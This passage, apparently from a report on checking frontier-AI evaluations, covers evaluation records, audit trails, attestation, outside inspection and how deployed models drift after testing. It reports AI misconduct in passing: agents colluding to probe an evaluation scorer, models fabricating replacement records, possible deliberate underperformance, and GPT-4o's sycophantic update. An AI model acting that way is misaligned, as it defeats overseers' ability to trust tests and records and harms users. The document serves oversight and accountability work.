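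OpenAI benefits if testers adopt its settings, but its argument is good where safety is concerned. A developer that cited 13.3% as evidence that Sol was weak would have missed nearly two-thirds of the performance available from two ordinary settings. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because a shared, minimal interface lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. It now publishes both kinds of score with labels. Neither necessarily shows the most a model can do. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

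### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, set out to make published results traceable on a large scale. Anka Reuel was also one of the Stanford researchers who criticised Astra's system card. The usual way to report a result is to give a model, a benchmark and a score, which hides most of what a reader needs to know about the test. Evaluation Cards replace the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels:

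1. The family is a group of related benchmarks.
2. The composite is a collection that combines several benchmarks, if the result belongs to one.
3. The benchmark is a particular test with its own data and scoring method.
4. The split is a part of that test, such as the algebra problems.
5. The metric is the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

For example, the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a path from the MATH family through the Artificial Analysis composite, the MATH-500 benchmark and its advanced-maths split to accuracy. The path matters because three organisations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Readers can use the paths to tell whether two scores should agree.

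Each card also has four signals, which are automatic checks on the published record.

| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings for a rerun: temperature (how random the output is) and the output limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents | It ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 descriptive fields have an entry | A well-described test may still be a bad one |
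| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and which known risks the benchmark carries | Reporters describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | It makes no allowance for chance |

Reuel and colleagues give no grades, and the cards only show what is missing. For readers who aren't researchers, missing settings appear as a plain sentence saying that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

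In June 2026 the cards covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, no record included the plan or the limits, although ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such details can matter. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model and benchmark, developers filled in none of the basic fields and outsiders filled in 16.6% of them on average.

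Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so readers can seldom compare two independent measurements. That party was often someone other than the developer. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. When several organisations had reported scores on the same metric, the scores often disagreed, differing by more than the 5% limit in 94 of 181 groups.

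The data come from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, and they over-represent English-language benchmarks and frontier-scale models. Reuel and colleagues don't know how the results they missed differ from those they found. A setting that a company mentions only in the text of a long system card may count as missing if nobody has entered it in the database.

Matching names is another source of error. The software has to recognise that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model, and it must also match different names for the same benchmark. In samples of 200 names, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, and the researchers had developed its rules on the same body of data. If it splits one benchmark into two, two reports of the same result look like single reports and the 98.2% is too high. If it merges two benchmarks, it creates false disagreements.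 One of the largest gaps in the collection is for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may have tested different ones.

The audit's figure for documentation needs even more caution. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the descriptive fields filled in, but many of these fields are filled from automatically written descriptions, which exist for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects the missing descriptions and is weak evidence of how well creators documented their benchmarks. The finding about settings is more persuasive because whoever ran a test must have known its settings.

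### Shared log formats

The results in Evaluation Cards come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public store for evaluation records. Programs convert the output of common testing tools, including Inspect AI and HELM, into this format. Each record has fields for the model, the harness and its version, the dataset, the scoring rule, the generation settings, the score, and the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Some records also include results for individual questions.

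A common format lets a program separate results that people would otherwise have to separate by hand. For example, one HELM record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and their average, 0.634. The software splits the record into six entries and labels the average as a summary so that nobody counts it as a sixth benchmark.

The format doesn't guarantee that a record is complete or true. The same GPT-4o record lists the version of HELM as "unknown", and a developer could fill in every field and still describe a run that never happened. The main benefit is that readers can see when a field is blank or "unknown", whereas they may not notice that a setting is missing from a press release.

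### Audit trails and write-once storage

Every Eval Ever records tests, while an audit trail also records what people decided. Ojewale and colleagues propose a chronological log of events from training to operation, including each evaluation, deployment and change of settings. The log also includes approvals and waivers, which are decisions to depart from a normal rule. Each entry for an approval or waiver states who made the decision, the reason, the models it covers and any conditions. If the invented model had scored 22% and the head of safety had released it anyway, the waiver would show who accepted the risk and for how long.

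They give the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must know which model version, prompt template and settings were live that day and who had approved them. This information is often scattered across testing tools, configuration files and email threads. An AI company investigating a disputed score would face much the same search.

A log is poor evidence if the company can quietly rewrite it, so Ojewale and colleagues link the entries in a hash chain. Each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before:

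hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes, and every later hash in the log is then wrong. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at entry 50.

But someone who controls the whole log can change entry 50 and recalculate everything after it. They can also delete the last ten entries and leave a chain that still looks valid. The company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, since an altered log won't match the hash the service holds. The company can share this hash without revealing the log. Ojewale and colleagues similarly suggest that companies that build on each other's models could exchange signed references to records while keeping the contents private.

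Write-once storage is a simpler protection, because the storage system prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period. OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommended keeping agents' transcripts in such storage. According to The Indian Express, the aim is to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits. Deliberate edits are also a realistic worry, since OpenAI's auditor agents have found models fabricating replacement records. But a company could follow these training guidelines and still keep the transcripts it used for its release decision in ordinary files.

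Both methods protect a record only after someone writes it. If a tester leaves out a run or enters the wrong checkpoint, they preserve the mistake. Even a complete log shows the order of events but not the reasons for them. An auditor might see that a company approved a model an hour after a good result replaced a bad one, but would have to interview people to learn whether the first run was faulty.

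Audit trails also have not been tested under demanding conditions. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that recording events takes little extra work. They have not yet studied whether auditors reach better conclusions with it, and they acknowledge that large systems would generate millions of records. For release evaluations, a developer could start with a much smaller log of test runs, reviews and approvals.

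### Proving which model was tested

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that outsiders currently can't confirm which system a company tested or whether its transcripts are complete. Tang proposes adding a hash to the name of every deployed model, which would also reveal when a product name starts to refer to a different model. A company could still publish a hash for one model and test another, so it would also record its system-card tests in a protected computing environment. It would deposit a copy of the model for later release, for instance once public models are more capable in every dangerous area. Anyone could then check the hash and rerun the tests, if the software always gives the same output for the same input.

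*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes verifiable testing from verifiable inference. Verifiable testing proves that a score came from a particular model and dataset under a stated procedure, while verifiable inference proves that a particular model produced an answer. A company that proved only its test scores could still serve customers a different model. If both proofs refer to the same weights, the customer knows that the tested model is the one answering.

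One way to provide such proof is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, about the program and model it has loaded. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an attestation can show that nobody has tampered with the code on AI chips and that the expected model is running, but only to people who trust the company that designed and made the hardware. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

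*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) uses this hardware to run safety benchmarks when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions both stay private, and users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August with the same kind of two-way secrecy, which keeps developers from learning the questions and training later models on them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. The pilot is encouraging, but it used a small model from an older generation, and tests of a frontier agent with tools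 and internet access would be harder to enclose.

Attesting to a dataset by hashing all of it before a test starts may not be enough if the program reads parts of it later, because someone could swap the file in between. *PAL*M* (2026) identifies this weakness in an existing system called Atlas, which also does not protect work done on graphics processors, where large models do most of their calculations.

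A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a company could prove that a model with fixed, secret weights had achieved a stated score on public questions. The paper demonstrated the method on a range of real models, but *PAL*M* notes that purely cryptographic methods still need a great deal of computing. For now, hardware attestation is probably more practical for a frontier model, although it requires trusting the chip maker.

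Neither method can prove that the test was a good one. A perfect attestation of Astra's 62.7% would confirm which model, games and harness were used, but readers would not learn from it that another harness gave 99.9%. It also would not show whether the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. A company could also run twenty attested tests and publish the proof of only the most favourable result. To prevent that, it would have to commit to its list of tests in advance and give an outside party a record of every run, published or not.

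## Inspection by people outside the company

A complete record of test runs is of little use to the public unless someone with no stake in the release reads it. The developer usually chooses that person and decides what they may see and how much they may publish. In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders see much more than before, but critics argued that OpenAI had delivered less than it promised.

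People often use "auditing" to mean any of four kinds of work by outsiders: repeating a test the developer has run, running a new test, reviewing the developer's reasoning, or checking whether the developer followed its own rules. A good result from one kind is weak evidence about the others. For example, someone who repeated OpenAI's refusal test on Astra could confirm the 91.5% score without learning whether that score was high enough, or whether OpenAI had reviewed the release as its framework requires.

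### The access each kind of work needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. The developer gives them minimal information about the model. At AL2, they have grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and they get substantial information. At AL3, they have white-box access, which lets them examine all the internals and fine-tune the model, and they get comprehensive information.

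The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the Code. The labels are confusing because AL1, the weakest level, corresponds to "best practice". They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when abilities change drastically or the release depends on the result. By that reasoning, Astra would have warranted AL3.

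The levels fit tests better than they fit the other kinds of inspection:

| Work | Question | Access to the model | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test | Is the reported score right? | Black-box, to the exact version tested | The questions, harness and settings |
| Run a new test | Did the developer miss something? | Black-box to find a danger; often deeper to rule one out | Time, and a version that does not refuse |
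| Review the reasoning | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Little or none | The full safety case and the results behind it |
| Audit compliance | Did the developer do what it promised? | Little or none | Decision records, logs and interviews with staff |

Someone reviewing a safety case may need all the information in AL3 but no access to the weights. Because the levels combine information and access to the weights, a developer that wants to protect its weights could offer AL1 and withhold documents that pose no risk to the weights.

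An outsider needs the same model to repeat a test, but the developer may have replaced it by then. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outsiders to keep access to a model after a newer version comes out. Continued access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

Running new tests requires more access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reports that an earlier evaluation team that examined GPT-4 said it would need access to the final version, and would have to do its own fine-tuning, before it could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities. Outside testers still seldom get that much access. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning and gave it a guide to setting up the harness, but this is still black-box access by the definitions above. Outside testers also often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's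 AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it invited a review of its reasoning. It supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could judge whether the public version left out anything important. But reviewers who work only from documents have to trust that the facts in them are right. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined document review with tests. Several companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house.

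Compliance audits are the least developed of the four, though some would be fairly simple. For example, an auditor who knew little about AI could take a random sample of OpenAI's top-priority alerts and check the logs to see whether staff dismissed each alert or paused the activity within the 30-minute deadline.

### Internal audit

A company's own employees can do some of this inspection through an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies normally have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds little evidence that the outside checks AI companies commission cover governance or compliance with safety frameworks, and proposes internal audit as a way to cover these areas.

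Internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the company's information, and they stay after an outside team has left. They can examine the model, including whether its classifiers reliably block harmful answers; the systems around it, including who can copy the weights; and the governance, including who can overrule an objection to a release. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because attackers find new methods and developers change the model. Findings about governance last longest and take the least effort to obtain. For example, an internal auditor at OpenAI could establish which version of the Preparedness Framework the company applied to Astra.

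Annual audits of release decisions would fall behind new releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would be released between audits. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits, which would keep the findings current but take more of the safety staff's time.

Under professional standards, internal audit counts as independent because it reports to the board. That makes it independent of management but not of the company, which employs the auditors and can keep their reports private. The board also approves the audit plan, so auditors who thought the board was failing would have to report that to the board itself. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that in-house teams raise more doubts about independence than outside firms do. They see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside specialists.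 The EU Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board, but lets them choose who does the work.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic pledged in September to bring in such evaluators and later announced an agreement with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table also includes METR's earlier, separate study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The table has no payment column because it is unclear who pays for any of this work.

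| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, study of pace | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | August 12 to October 29 | Interviews | METR published its conclusions freely; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic and METR, embedded | "Employee-like access" to offices, hardware, tools and systems | Unclear | Staff should share information, except on subjects such as model architectures | Unclear |
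| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI selects the staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
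| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internals during training, to find and fix faults | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings |

The Anthropic terms come from The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* and METR's account of its study. The OpenAI terms come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the announcements that thezvi quotes.

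OpenAI's four agreements differ a lot. Apollo will test specific claims and publish its conclusions, with a section on the questions it couldn't assess. Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. Its work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public shouldn't count it as an inspection. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so it has a better chance of finding a failure OpenAI hasn't thought of.

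### Employee-like access

In September, Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the access an employee would have, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which retells NPR's story, assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI approved in advance, and they can't read its internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The objection is strong because an assessor with a fixed list of contacts might never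 have met the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about security before the summer's escapes.

The scope is also narrower than the assessors wanted. METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Apollo argued on October 1 that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access", in a post listed on the page of Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Apollo then accepted a four-month pilot in which OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI make so many of the final decisions.

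OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also has a process for confirming things that assessors learn informally. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

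The lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Still, the access is substantial and goes well beyond AL1, covering checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's decision to admit credible assessors voluntarily, but insists that this is not what Altman promised. "Employee-like" access has limits at Anthropic too, since its staff may not discuss model architectures with METR.

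Developers have good reasons for some limits on outside evaluators' access. Evaluators who visit several companies might carry one company's ideas to another, and evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the developer's premises and records of which files each evaluator opened. These measures protect files, but an employee can still reveal a secret design in conversation.

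### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with that person to disappear.

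Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement by OpenAI's research leaders. In it, they again denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns and said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in public.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. The researchers' open letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according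 to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had warned that new model designs could make AI harder to monitor, and they believe OpenAI fired them for their safety work.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages might indicate a leak or ordinary caution. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone less critical of it. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about five weeks later.

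Whoever is right, employees who saw METR's main contact lose his job will probably be more careful about what they tell the next assessor. A clear written rule about what staff may share would protect them and the company's secrets. Anthropic's instruction to share everything outside listed categories is closer to such a rule than a list of approved people.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a short inspection can find. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit organisation worked at OpenAI for two days. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. In its August report, METR said that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

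The three-person team could not have read all 70,000 items themselves in six eight-hour days, because each person would have had to read about eight a minute. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often missed key details.

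An unreliable AI reader weakens some findings more than others. A program can count messages in a log, and another person can check the count. The finding about the agents' aims is more vulnerable because it depends on what their messages meant. Investigators can estimate the AI's error rate by checking a random sample of its verdicts. If they read 200 and found 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 6% and 14%. But they would still know little about whether the AI had missed the one message that explained the attack.

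Mother Jones fairly called the inspection "not exactly a complete study". It was still worth doing because OpenAI, which had far more time and staff for its own inquiry, also had an interest in how the story came out. More days on site would have helped with the reading, but researchers would still have lacked good methods for understanding what many agents are doing when they work together, a problem Greenblatt also pointed out.

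### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much longer for its study of Anthropic, published on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered that figure very uncertain.

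METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, which outsiders could not have done with public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump.

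In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also pointed out weaknesses in its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

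But readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz reports that the analysis of what might slow progress down is among the missing parts. Readers would most want to see the evidence for this part, because METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but lacked confidence in that conclusion.

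Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. The second argument is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a second assessor, who could read the full version under the same confidentiality rules and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

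The study is also a rather easy test of whether METR is free to publish bad news. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors even though it alarms people who worry about safety. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards didn't work would have been a harder test.

### Who pays, who accredits and who acts

An assessor who depends on the company's money has a reason to be lenient. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said it had sometimes paid private consultants for evaluations but had not made payment depend on what they found. That prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but a consultant who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to embarrass the client. Unpaid evaluators also depend on the developer, because it can deny them access to its next model. METR acknowledged early on that AI companies had given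 it non-public access and computing credits. Both kinds of dependence would be weaker if every developer had to pay into a fund and a public body chose the assessors.

No general licence exists for evaluators of frontier models. Charnock and colleagues cite AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the question at hand. It deals more with the conditions of an evaluation than with the evaluators' competence. The 2025 versions of two California bills addressed accreditation. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Enrolment would identify auditors but not show that they are competent.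 Legal protection would create plenty of demand for certification, but certifiers might then compete for clients by being lenient, unless the state withdrew the designation of lenient certifiers.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord. NDTV Profit reported in September that the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it, only embarrassment and perhaps political pressure.

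The main action an assessor can take alone is to publish its findings, and the terms for doing so have improved. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. Under the November terms, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will be able to warn the public, but a warning published months after the tests may come too late to affect a release.

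The study of Anthropic has already raised the question of what happens after an adverse finding. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the results with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish replied to the report by promising new safety and security measures and Anthropic's own analysis of where it stands against the policy, so the company itself will decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

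## How a model changes after it has been tested

Tests by an outside assessor or the developer apply only to the model tested, which the developer may change the next day. For example, a smile detector's model card stays accurate until its maker releases new weights.

An answer from ChatGPT depends on much more than the model's weights. The developer also writes a system prompt (standing instructions that users normally don't see), connects tools, adds filters, and runs software that spreads the work over many chips and routes each request to a model. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, therefore argue that people should assess the deployed system as a whole, not the model alone. A fluent answer can be wrong because a document was out of date or because the system sent the request to a model too weak for it, and testing the strongest model by itself would reveal neither fault.

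Any of these parts can change after the tests, and the people who depend on them may not find out:

| What changes | Example | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in a developer's update | GPT-4o, April 2025 | The developer knows about the update but may miss its effects; customers may notice a new tone |
| Weights, in a customer's fine-tuning | Harmless training data that weakens refusals | The customer knows that it trained the model, but perhaps not that refusals weakened; the developer may know nothing if the weights are public |
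| System prompt and default settings | Claude Code, spring 2026 | The developer knows; customers may notice only that answers are worse |
| Tools | An assistant gains access to email (hypothetical) | Customers notice a new tool, but probably not a change in how an old one works |
| Filters | Microsoft's extra filter on OpenAI's models | Customers notice a stricter filter when it blocks them; a looser one may escape everyone except people looking for gaps |
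| Serving software | Claude, August and September 2025 | Perhaps nobody at first, including the developer |
| Version behind a product name | DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" | The developer knows; customers know if they read the release notes |

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out new weights for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

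OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The company had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

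Results from the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI decided that the users' positive reaction outweighed the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

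A larger trial would probably not have helped, because people often like being flattered. A flattering model will score highly on a test that counts approving users, however many take part. The experts' unease was the only sign that OpenAI needed a different measure.

Outsiders had little chance to spot the problem in advance. OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards for big launches, but it did not announce this update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and the release notes gave too little information about them. By OpenAI's count, the model had received five major updates since May 2024, all under the same name. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

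### The same weights, different answers

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that serves Claude. The first, from August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. The second, from August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

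The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, which is very hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. About eight questions would go to the wrong servers. Even if the model failed all eight, its score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points, roughly half the score's standard error of about 1.3 points.

On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made the misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google rarely encountered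 this fault, so complaints varied by platform.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. A growing number of complaints finally prompted an investigation in late August, more than three weeks after the first fault appeared. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. Its account concerns poor answers and doesn't mention weakened refusals, but a safety test run on a correctly configured server would also have missed any problems on the misconfigured ones.

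Changes to a product's instructions and settings can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Later that month, it made a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. The change kept clearing it on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short. Models used directly through the API were unaffected, so a developer who tested Claude Opus 4.6 there would not have seen these problems.

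The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Staff had also been less likely to notice problems because many used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic now intends to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt and to have more employees use the public build.

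Anthropic explained the change in reasoning effort in a message inside the program, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. So even when a developer announces a change, most customers may end up using a product that performs differently from the one the developer tested.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model for their own work, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A bank might fine-tune a model on its correspondence so that it writes in the house style. The bank's customers would then be using a modified model, while the developer's safety tests cover only the original.

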